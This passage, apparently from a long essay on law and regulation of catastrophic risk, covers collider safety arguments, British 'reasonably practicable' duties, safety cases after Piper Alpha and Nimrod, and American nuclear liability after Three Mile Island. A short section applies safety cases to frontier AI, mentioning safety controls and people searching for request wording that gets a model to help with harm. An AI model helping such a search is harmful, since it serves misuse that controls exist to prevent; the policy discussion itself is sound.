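American courts can forbid an activity solely because it is unreasonably dangerous, but they rarely do. Johnson's closest precedent is a 1946 case in which a railway tried to stop a Kentucky mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up the ground near its track. The trial judge thought a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed his decision because a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", a principle that would also have closed the cricket ground if applied literally.

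### When the safety argument might be wrong

Suppose a judge did have to decide, and the physicists put the risk at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the probability of disaster if the physicists' argument is right. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the full probability has two parts:

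P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The first part is 1 in a billion times 0.999, which is still about 1 in a billion. The second is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

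A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

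The probability of disaster if the argument failed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the other two figures the same and multiplies the total by 6.5 billion, roughly the world's population in 2008.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million | About 6,500 |
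| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million | About 660 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million | About 13 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 6.5 |

The figure might still be very low, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York, which had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting the error, they still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

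The formula therefore shows that one argument, however precise, cannot justify confidence that a risk is as low as one in a billion unless there is a separate reason to expect safety if the argument fails. It does not show that colliders are dangerous. Independent arguments can supply that separate reason, and Ord and colleagues praise the layers of argument in the 2008 paper for doing so. They still thought the paper did too little to settle the matter, and wanted people from outside physics to help assess what remained.

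### Kent's complaint about the bounds

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent had already objected to how colleagues described the risk from RHIC. Two groups had used the survival of the Moon and the stars to calculate upper bounds on the chance of a strangelet disaster. One group described its main bound, 1 in 50 million over the machine's ten-year life, as "safe and stringent". For a world population of 6 billion, that means up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, after revision, was 1 in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths. Its first version had been ten times weaker, and the group had said that bounds of this kind left "a comfortable margin of error".

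A bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Kent accepts that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct, and the second group considered its theoretical arguments convincing enough without the bounds. But he argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound. He doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, though this is P × L with deaths in place of dollars.

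Some of those involved at CERN and Brookhaven, RHIC's home laboratory, proposed comparing the risk with that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is perhaps 1 in a billion a year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse those deaths by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. By analogy with British policy on radioactive waste, he suggested a limit well below 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate that, because if the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the annual chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in a trillion. Kent thought more research could at least have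 tightened RHIC's risk bounds considerably. His own paper misstated one of those bounds by a factor of two, and he published a correction in 2015 after Johnson queried it.

### What a judge could examine

Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* shows why cost-benefit analysis might not help a judge. Richard Posner, a judge, had estimated that RHIC would produce a net loss of $100 million once he included a 1 in 10 million annual risk of human extinction. He assumed research benefits of $250 million a year, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, and valued each life at $50,000. Johnson changed these to $350 million and $35,000, which are no less plausible, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

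Nor could a judge check the physics. Johnson proposes that courts examine how likely the scientists are to be wrong, under four headings:

- **Defective theory.** How new is the theory behind the safety case, and how often has it changed?
- **Faulty work.** How many steps, assumptions and borrowed data could contain a mistake?
- **Credulity and neglect.** Could groupthink or the culture of the laboratory have hidden a problem?
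- **Bias and influence.** Do the assessors have careers or money at stake?

He thinks CERN does poorly on this test. Its safety argument had changed twice in under ten years, and all five members of its 2008 safety group came from its own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". CERN also told its officials to say that the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

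Johnson would also compare what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that financial experts had been shortsighted and had conflicts of interest, and that even unlikely events need attention if the damage could be great enough. Yet she was content to rely on physicists about black holes, and admitted that she did not quite know how to resolve the tension.

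Courts handle this sort of evidence well and can use it to estimate P(not A) roughly, but it is much less useful for estimating P(X|not A). Almost any experiment at the edge of knowledge relies on new theory, and the people who understand the experiment best usually want to run it, so a judge who stopped everything that did badly under these headings would stop a lot of harmless science. Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC.

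### Imagined harms

If tiny probabilities count whenever the possible harm is vast enough, an objector could block any project by imagining a vast enough harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises his victim a reward so enormous that handing over a wallet seems worthwhile even if the chance he is honest is minuscule. Johnson shares this worry and warns that frivolous objectors could use the courts to halt any science too complicated for a judge to follow.

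Ord and colleagues consider someone who drops a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider is different because physicists had published theories under which it might make black holes. Johnson makes a similar point against the physicist who joked that the LHC had a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance of almost anything, but the LHC's critics were worried about a specific mechanism.

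Requiring a mechanism rules out the pencil and the dragons, but a determined plaintiff can usually find one, and Sancho and Wagner had three. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking small risks of huge harm seriously, suggests considering who is raising the concern. It adds that the objection to counting tiny risks hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

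*The Wagon Mound (No 2)* suggests a further safeguard, which is to consider what the objector wants done. A remote chance of disaster is a weak reason to abandon a collider that cost billions, but it may well justify paying for an independent review. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, who thought the 2008 safety paper had left some risk open, suggested that CERN raise the LHC's energy in small steps rather than shut it down. That would have offered little protection against a black hole that took centuries to grow, but it would have cost far less than closure. CERN did start at half the design energy and came close to full energy only in 2015, but mainly because a faulty electrical connection had wrecked part of the machine in 2008.

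## Reasonably practicable: British safety regulation

British regulators routinely assess the dangers of chemical plants, oil platforms and nuclear reactors before they operate, which American judges declined to do for a collider. The regulators use a standard related to reasonable care but stricter. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that judges defined in a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine.

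### The mine roadway

A man named Edwards died when part of an underground roadway gave way, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. The legal charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains in *Edwards v National Coal Board* that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed was liable unless it proved that securing them had not been reasonably practicable, so the widow did not have to prove carelessness.

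The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in all its mines would cost too much. But it only had to support the roadways that needed it, and in 1949 the Court of Appeal found for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. To escape liability, the owner must show that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count.

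Asquith's test was stricter than the Hand test of two years earlier because it excused an owner only if the burden of precautions was far larger than the expected loss, not just larger.

### Spending ten times the benefit

Suppose a precaution costs B and cuts the probability of a loss L from p₀ to p₁. A British employer must take it unless

B > k × (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where k is called the disproportion factor. With k = 1 this is a plain cost-benefit test, the same as Hand's.

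The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, gives its inspectors a worked example in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt another 300 less badly. At 2003 prices, HSE valued each death prevented at about £1.34 million and all the casualties from one explosion at about £37 million. The expected loss over the plant's 25-year lifetime is therefore £9,283.

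With a factor of 1, the company need not spend more than £9,283 to eliminate the danger. With a factor of 10, which HSE thinks is about the highest likely in such a case, it might have to spend up to about £93,000. A £50,000 safety system that eliminated the danger would be optional with a factor of 1 but compulsory with a factor of 10.

Even £93,000 seems little to spend on preventing an explosion that would kill 20 people. The limit is low because the estimated probability is low. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be about £9.3 million. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a company whose costs only just exceed the limit has not made a compelling case for omitting the safety measure.

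The disproportion factor also changes the result for the company that could prevent a trillion-dollar loss for $50 million a year. A factor of 10 lowers the annual chance of the loss at which the company must spend the money from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000, so it must spend it under either expert's estimate. HSE argues that giving more weight to safety as the risk rises partly makes up for imprecise estimates.

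No court has fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE also thinks the judgment should reflect that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, but the courts have given no guidance on that either.

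### Duties that apply before an accident

The Coal Board became liable only after a man had died, but under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 an employer can commit a crime even if nobody gets hurt. The Act gives employers a general duty to protect their workers (section 2) and anyone else their work might endanger (section 3), so far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1993 case about legionella bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the bacteria had actually endangered a passer-by.

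Inspectors can order improvements by a deadline or stop a dangerous activity at once, without waiting for a prosecution. If there is one, section 40 requires the employer to prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable, whereas in a negligence claim the victim must prove fault. Victims cannot use section 40 themselves, because the Act's general duties create no right to sue.

The Act also avoids part of the judgment-proof problem. HSE ignores a company's size and finances when it decides whether a precaution is reasonably practicable, so a firm that could not pay damages after a disaster must still take precautions against one. HSE also warns inspectors that even a universal industry practice may not be good enough, so a company cannot rely on custom to protect it. Hand took the same view of tugs without radios.

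Foreseeability still limits the duty, since HSE expects employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. Whether they need to consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on how bad the consequences would be.

### Three bands of risk

A test that only compares costs with benefits would let a company expose someone to a very high risk if removing the risk were expensive enough. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. HSE published them in 1988 and set out a general framework in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001.

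The framework has three bands. An unacceptable risk is too high whatever the benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that HSE would not usually ask for more precautions, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable ones still applies. Tolerable risks fall between these two, and people accept them for benefits such as jobs and electricity. The operator must assess tolerable risks properly, review them periodically and keep them "as low as reasonably practicable", which engineers shorten to ALARP.

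HSE's guideline figures, all per year, are as follows.

| Risk | Broadly acceptable below | Unacceptable above |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more | No general figure | 1 in 5,000 |

These guidelines are not legal limits, and the upper ones are lenient. HSE admits that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the annual risk of death in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, was about 1 in 14,600. In June 2025 HSE (2025) said it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

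Both sides of the philosophical dispute about negligence could approve of part of HSE's approach. Above the upper limit, HSE protects each person regardless of cost, much as the Kantians want. Below it, HSE weighs costs against benefits, with a bias towards safety. HSE has also given a number for the point at which a risk becomes too high, which Jaeger said no Kantian writer had tried to do.

The limit for multiple deaths has a narrower basis: ministers' decision that the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements. HSE says the figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam. Applying it to a global catastrophe is even more doubtful. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed 5 million people would be 1 in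 500 million a year. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed safety arguments applies to any figure that low.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Numerical limits are useful only if somebody has worked out what could go wrong. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked from the plate covering the gap and exploded. The platform's internal walls could resist fire but not a blast. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the fire. The heat then burst the high-pressure gas pipelines. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom had waited in the accommodation block for helicopters that could not land.

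Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry and published its report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*, in 1990. He found that the work permit system, which should have alerted the night shift to the missing valve, had failed. He also found that Occidental, the operator, had not properly assessed the danger from the gas pipelines. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before the fire, and Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe.

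Cullen recommended that each operator produce a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that it has identified the possible major accidents and controlled the risks. He thought more rules and more inspection visits would not have been enough. An offshore operator has to work out how a fire or explosion could start, estimate how likely and severe each accident would be, and show that its equipment, management and evacuation plans are adequate. Nuclear and onshore chemical plants already had similar requirements. Regulations made in 1992 extended them offshore and prohibited an installation from operating unless HSE had accepted its safety case. On his recommendation, HSE also took over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which had been promoting oil production at the same time.

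The regulator's knowing less than the company matters less under this system, because the company proposes the precautions and the regulator looks for weaknesses. The government does not have to write a complete set of rules in advance, which the more prescriptive American offshore system of the time required. A company also has to study its worst possible accident before it can submit a safety case, whereas under negligence law it might have preferred not to commission the study.

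### Whether safety cases work

No fire or explosion on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed anywhere near as many people, which is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work. If the old system would have produced a disaster on that scale once every 20 years on average, the chance of going 30 years without one would still have been about 22 per cent. The industry also made other changes after 1988, such as fitting emergency valves to pipelines, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the safety cases.

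Leaks are more frequent than disasters and so give a better measure of safety, but they did not fall steadily. In 2010 HSE reported 85 major and significant offshore oil and gas leaks in a year, up from 61 the year before. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that most writing on the subject explained how to prepare a safety case and little of it tested whether safety cases work. She also worried about confirmation bias, because engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them try to show that it is unsafe.

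The loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan supports her argument. Fuel leaked and caught fire shortly after mid-air refuelling on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. BAE had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as a formality. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would probably have prevented the accident.

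He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and less bureaucratic, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind people that they were looking for risks. The same complaint has come up in the nuclear industry. The economist John Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, asked for safety cases to become documents that operators use, instead of a "paper exercise for regulatory approval". The Office for Nuclear Regulation, ONR (2026), agrees that safety cases are primarily for operators.

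### Too lenient or too strict?

In 2005 the European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice (Case C-127/05), arguing that "so far as is reasonably practicable" weakened the duty that a 1989 European directive placed on employers. The directive obliged them to ensure workers' safety and contained no general exception for precautions that cost too much. If the Commission had won, employers would have faced something much closer to strict liability.

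The court dismissed the case in June 2007. According to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, it held that the directive imposed a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, so it did not require liability without fault. The Commission had also failed to prove, as it was required to, that the British wording fell short. The victory was narrower than British officials suggested. The barrister Brent McDonald pointed out in *Being reasonable* that the court's adviser, Advocate General Mengozzi, had supported dismissal but had expressed reservations about how much the British clause allowed employers to plead.

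Fingleton argues that the standard is too strict, at least for nuclear power. He describes a reactor design to which the developer added expensive ventilation filters, cutting emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. He says developers often make such changes because arguing with the regulator would take more effort. He would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate", taking into account the likelihood of harm and the number of people it might affect.

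He has some legal support. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a case about deafness among factory workers, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute (quoted in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon). Lawyers disagree about whether the remark binds other courts.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to have an expert panel clarify by June 2026 what the three bands mean for nuclear power. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings in late July. According to an analysis reported in Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026), the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

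ONR has proposed that its inspectors stop seeking improvements once the annual dose to anyone outside a nuclear site is below 0.1 millisieverts, five times the previous level. This looks sensible, since the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. Weakening the gross disproportion test for large accidents is harder to defend. Everyday radiation doses can be measured, but the probability of a meltdown can only be estimated, so the margin for error matters much more for large accidents.

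### Safety cases for AI

Several researchers want AI developers to adopt this approach. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, as nuclear and aviation companies do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes the arguments a developer could make. The simplest is that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, the developer could argue that safety controls would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted not to try. For much more powerful systems, developers might have to rely on the advice of other AI systems that have been shown to be credible.

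A regulator could also set numerical limits like HSE's. California's SB 53 has a similar casualty threshold but no maximum frequency like HSE's 1 in 5,000 a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that stating how much risk is too much is the more principled approach, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to base decisions mainly on it. The paper recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to assist with a serious cyberattack, and having companies act on those because they are easier to test.

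The lack of failure data is a serious objection. Chemical engineers also lack direct data on explosions expected once in 100,000 years, but they can estimate the risk from the recorded failure rates of valves, pumps and alarms. An AI model has no comparable parts. Its behaviour can change with the wording of a request, a criminal may be searching for wording that gets it to help, and one model's record of safe use may be a poor guide to the safety of the next.

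A safety case does not strictly need a probability, and evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous may be convincing without one. Once the model can do it, the developer has to show that its controls are good enough, and who bears the burden of proof becomes very important. In a negligence claim, the lack of data hurts the claimant, who has to prove that a precaution was worth taking. Under the British system it hurts the developer, and a regulator who insisted on the 1 in 5,000 limit could refuse permission just because nobody could estimate the frequency.

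## Three Mile Island and capped nuclear liability

American electricity companies had no accident record to go on when they first considered nuclear power in the 1950s. As Judge Anthony Scirica recounts in *In re TMI* (1995), they told Congress that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that they would leave the business unless Congress limited their liability for one. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which aimed to protect the public and encourage the new industry. Each reactor owner had to buy as much private insurance as it could get, which was $60 million at the time, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Victims of one accident could recover no more than $560 million in total.

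### Who pays now

Congress has since moved most of the cost to reactor owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement for large reactors. An owner must insure each site for $500 million, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. For the 95 reactors in the pool, that comes to about $15 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge and the site's own insurance bring the total to about $16.3 billion. The industry is not liable for damage beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

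Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. They also bear all the liability, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident.

Since 1966 the Act has made owners give up most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a radioactive release that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers substantial and likely to cause substantial damage off the site. Victims then do not have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the radiation caused their injury. They have three years to sue from when they could have discovered the injury and its cause.

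The latest renewal, in 2024, extended the Act from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065. According to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024), the renewal also raised the cover for accidents abroad involving Department of Energy contractors from $500 million to $2 billion. The expiry date matters only for new reactors, since existing ones keep their cover for as long as they operate.

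### The Supreme Court upholds the cap

In the 1970s two organisations and 40 people who lived near planned reactors in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, and a federal judge struck it down. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), he found that the cap allowed a company to destroy property without compensation, irrationally made a few citizens bear the cost of accidents, and encouraged irresponsibility about safety.

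The Supreme Court reversed him in 1978. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Envtl. Study Group* reports that the justices accepted that $560 million was not even close to an estimate of the possible damage. They thought the cap was a rational way to promote nuclear power, and that Congress had protected victims sufficiently by committing itself to compensate them for losses above the cap. That commitment was weaker than a fund because it depended on what a future Congress decided.

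The justices also rejected the finding that the cap encouraged irresponsibility. They reasoned that it did not make the licensing review any less strict, and that the company would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. The accident at Three Mile Island tested that prediction nine months later.

### The accident and the first payments

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, several pumps that helped to cool Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, stopped. The Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation* (1999) recounts what followed. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. The operators did not realise that water was escaping through it, and they turned off most of the emergency cooling water, believing that this would keep the system from overfilling. Within three hours, as much as two-thirds of the reactor core was above the water and overheating.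 Radioactive gas later escaped through the ventilation system of a neighbouring building.

Insurers paid quickly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over economic loss, which negligence law often does not compensate. *TMI-2*, a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, records a $20 million fund set up in 1981 for more than 15,000 claims by residents and businesses within 25 miles.

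Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the pool of other reactor owners paid nothing. In 1981 Pennsylvania's governor proposed a $1 billion clean-up plan, so the justices were right that the company would lose more than its neighbours. But little radiation had escaped, and the comparison would be very different if an accident contaminated a city.

### Dose limits in place of a jury

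More than 2,000 people also claimed that radiation from the accident had given them tumours, mostly cancerous. Their lawsuits moved between state and federal courts until Congress amended the Act in 1988 and consolidated them in one federal court. The NRC had not declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the claimants still had to prove a breach of duty, and the judges had to decide what the duty was.

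Federal regulations contained two possible standards. The first was a set of fixed limits, including a dose to members of the public of 0.5 rem a year (a rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for its effect on the body) and maximum concentrations of radioactive material at the plant's boundary. The second required operators to keep releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", taking account of cost and technology, much like the British duty. The trial judge combined them, so that an operator would be liable if it exceeded the fixed limits, or if it met them but exceeded a set of much lower targets without having made its best efforts.

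Scirica, writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that only the fixed limits counted. If juries decided what was reasonably achievable, they would apply a standard very close to ordinary negligence and set safety standards plant by plant, a job Congress had reserved for federal regulators. An operator "acting in the utmost good faith and diligence" might still lose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994) had already reported a similar ruling by another appeals court, which treated federal regulations as the only measure of an operator's duty.

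A nuclear operator breaches its duty of care only if it releases more radiation than the regulations allow. This made breach easy to prove at Three Mile Island, because the companies admitted that the releases had exceeded the concentration limits at the plant boundary. Nobody had to show that a reasonable operator would have noticed the open valve. The same rule means that an operator that stays within the limits is not liable for a release, even if a cheap precaution would have reduced it further. Dose limits also don't measure how close a plant came to disaster. If a badly run reactor half melts but the containment building keeps the radiation in, the operator has not breached this duty, and only the regulator can act on the bad management.

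Juries kept more power over damages. In 1974 plutonium contaminated the body and apartment of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma. She died in a car crash soon afterwards, and her father sued over the contamination. A jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out punitive damages under state law. A $10 million penalty affects how a company runs its plant, but the majority thought Congress had chosen to tolerate that tension with federal control.

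The Third Circuit likewise allowed the Three Mile Island claimants to seek punitive damages under Pennsylvania law, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re TMI* (1995). A jury could therefore have punished the companies, though it could not have set the standard of care. The claimants could not prove causation, however, so no jury considered punitive damages.

### Whose cancer did the reactor cause?

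Official studies estimated that the two million people living in the area received an average of 1.4 millirem of radiation from the accident, and that nobody off the site received more than about 100 millirem. The average American receives 360 millirem a year from all sources. One group of government scientists predicted 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people.

The claimants argued that the official monitors had missed a narrow, dense plume of gas from a "blowout" on the first afternoon. Their lawyers chose to try to prove that each of ten test claimants had received at least 10 rem, a hundred times the official maximum. The expert who had developed the blowout theory withdrew his testimony in a voicemail to the companies' lawyer, and other experts tried to infer the dose from trees and chromosomes. The trial judge excluded most of this evidence as scientifically unreliable,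 and without it the ten could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses.

The Third Circuit upheld that decision in 1999 but revived the claims of the other 2,000 or so plaintiffs, who had not had their own hearing. They were limited to the evidence their lawyers had already gathered, and *In re TMI Cases Consolidated II* (Nygaard, 2002) upheld the dismissal of their claims too. Later that month, the Associated Press' *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say* reported that lawyers for 1,990 of them said they could do nothing more.

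Better experts might not have saved these claims. Radiation leaves no known marker in the cells that become cancerous, so a doctor cannot tell whether it caused a particular tumour. The only evidence is statistical. Suppose 100,000 people each receive 10 rem, the dose that the test claimants alleged. On figures that the court quotes, about 20,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and the radiation would kill about 790 more. The probability that it caused any one of those deaths is

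790 ÷ (20,000 + 790) = 3.8 per cent.

A claimant has to show a probability of more than 50 per cent that the radiation caused the cancer. All 20,790 families would therefore lose, and the company would pay nothing for killing 790 people. The probability varies with age and type of cancer, but these averages suggest that most of the test claimants would have lost even if the judge had accepted the doses they alleged. To reach 50 per cent, the radiation would have to double the number of cancer deaths. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as the court assumed, that would take about 250 rem, which is 700 years of the average American's exposure.

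Asbestos claims are easier to prove than radiation claims because mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, almost never occurs without asbestos. Judge Theodore McKee (2017) draws this contrast in *McMunn v. Babcock & Wilcox Power Generation Group, Inc.*, in which more than 70 people with over a dozen types of cancer sued over a uranium fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. He agreed that they had to lose, but described the burden on such claimants as "almost insurmountable". He pointed out that strict liability would not remove this burden, since they would still have to prove that the plant's radiation made them ill.

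One remedy is to pay each family in proportion to the probability that the company caused the death. If each of the 20,790 families received 3.8 per cent of its loss, the company would pay the equivalent of 790 full awards, which matches the harm it did. This gives the company the right incentive but compensates people badly. The families of the 790 would get a small fraction of their loss, and 96 per cent of the money would go to families whose relatives would have died anyway.

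A presidential commission recommended a compromise in 1990. One version would pay in full when the probability that radiation had caused the illness was at least 50 per cent, and pay smaller awards down to a cut-off of 20 per cent. The average claimant exposed to 10 rem would still receive nothing. McKee thought the most promising approach was one a trial court had used in a case about nuclear weapons tests. Once claimants in an exposed group showed that their illness was consistent with radiation exposure, the court presumed that the radiation had caused it unless the defendant proved otherwise. He accepted that courts applying such a loose test might reach different results on similar facts.

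### When the company cannot pay

After a very large accident, causation may be obvious and the company may simply run out of money. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company with assets A cannot lose more than A, however large the loss L is. If L is larger than A, the company has a financial reason to take a precaution only when

B < P × A,

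although the Hand test asks whether B < P × L.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and a $60 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected loss is $1 billion, nearly 17 times the cost of the precaution, so leaving it out is negligent. But the company can lose only its $10 billion in assets, so it expects to pay just $10 million. Skipping the precaution saves it $50 million on average. Only a company with more than $60 billion in assets would buy the precaution to avoid liability.

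Shavell also showed that this problem can be less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the precaution costs $60 million and only halves the risk, and the company has $100 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution would cut the company's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, so the company would not take it. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution has been reasonably careful and owes nothing. Its expected payment would fall from $100 million to zero, so it would take the precaution. This advantage depends on the court knowing which precaution was reasonable. The company with $10 billion would still not take the precaution, because it would save no more than $10 million under either rule.

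### What insurance and pooling repair

Compulsory insurance makes money available whether or not the company survives. It can also improve safety. If an insurer covered the whole trillion-dollar loss and could see whether the company had taken the precaution, it would charge about $1 billion more if the company had not, so the company would spend the $60 million on the precaution. An insurer that could not tell careful companies from careless ones would have to charge them all the same premium, which would remove the incentive.

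No insurer can cover a trillion dollars, though. If the cover is $16.3 billion, the size of the American nuclear fund, the expected payout is $16.3 million. Even a perfectly informed insurer would not cut the premium enough to justify a $60 million precaution.

Pooling raises far more money than the $500 million in coverage that insurers will sell for a single site, but it weakens the safety incentive of the company most able to prevent an accident. After a disaster at one reactor, its owner pays the same $165.9 million per reactor, including the surcharge, as owners who did nothing wrong. A careless owner may also lose its own reactor, which is probably a stronger financial reason for care than the shared payment.

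However, every owner has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. In 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect its members. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The liability pool does not fully explain this cooperation, because another meltdown would also have threatened every owner's licence and public support.

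### Is the cap a subsidy?

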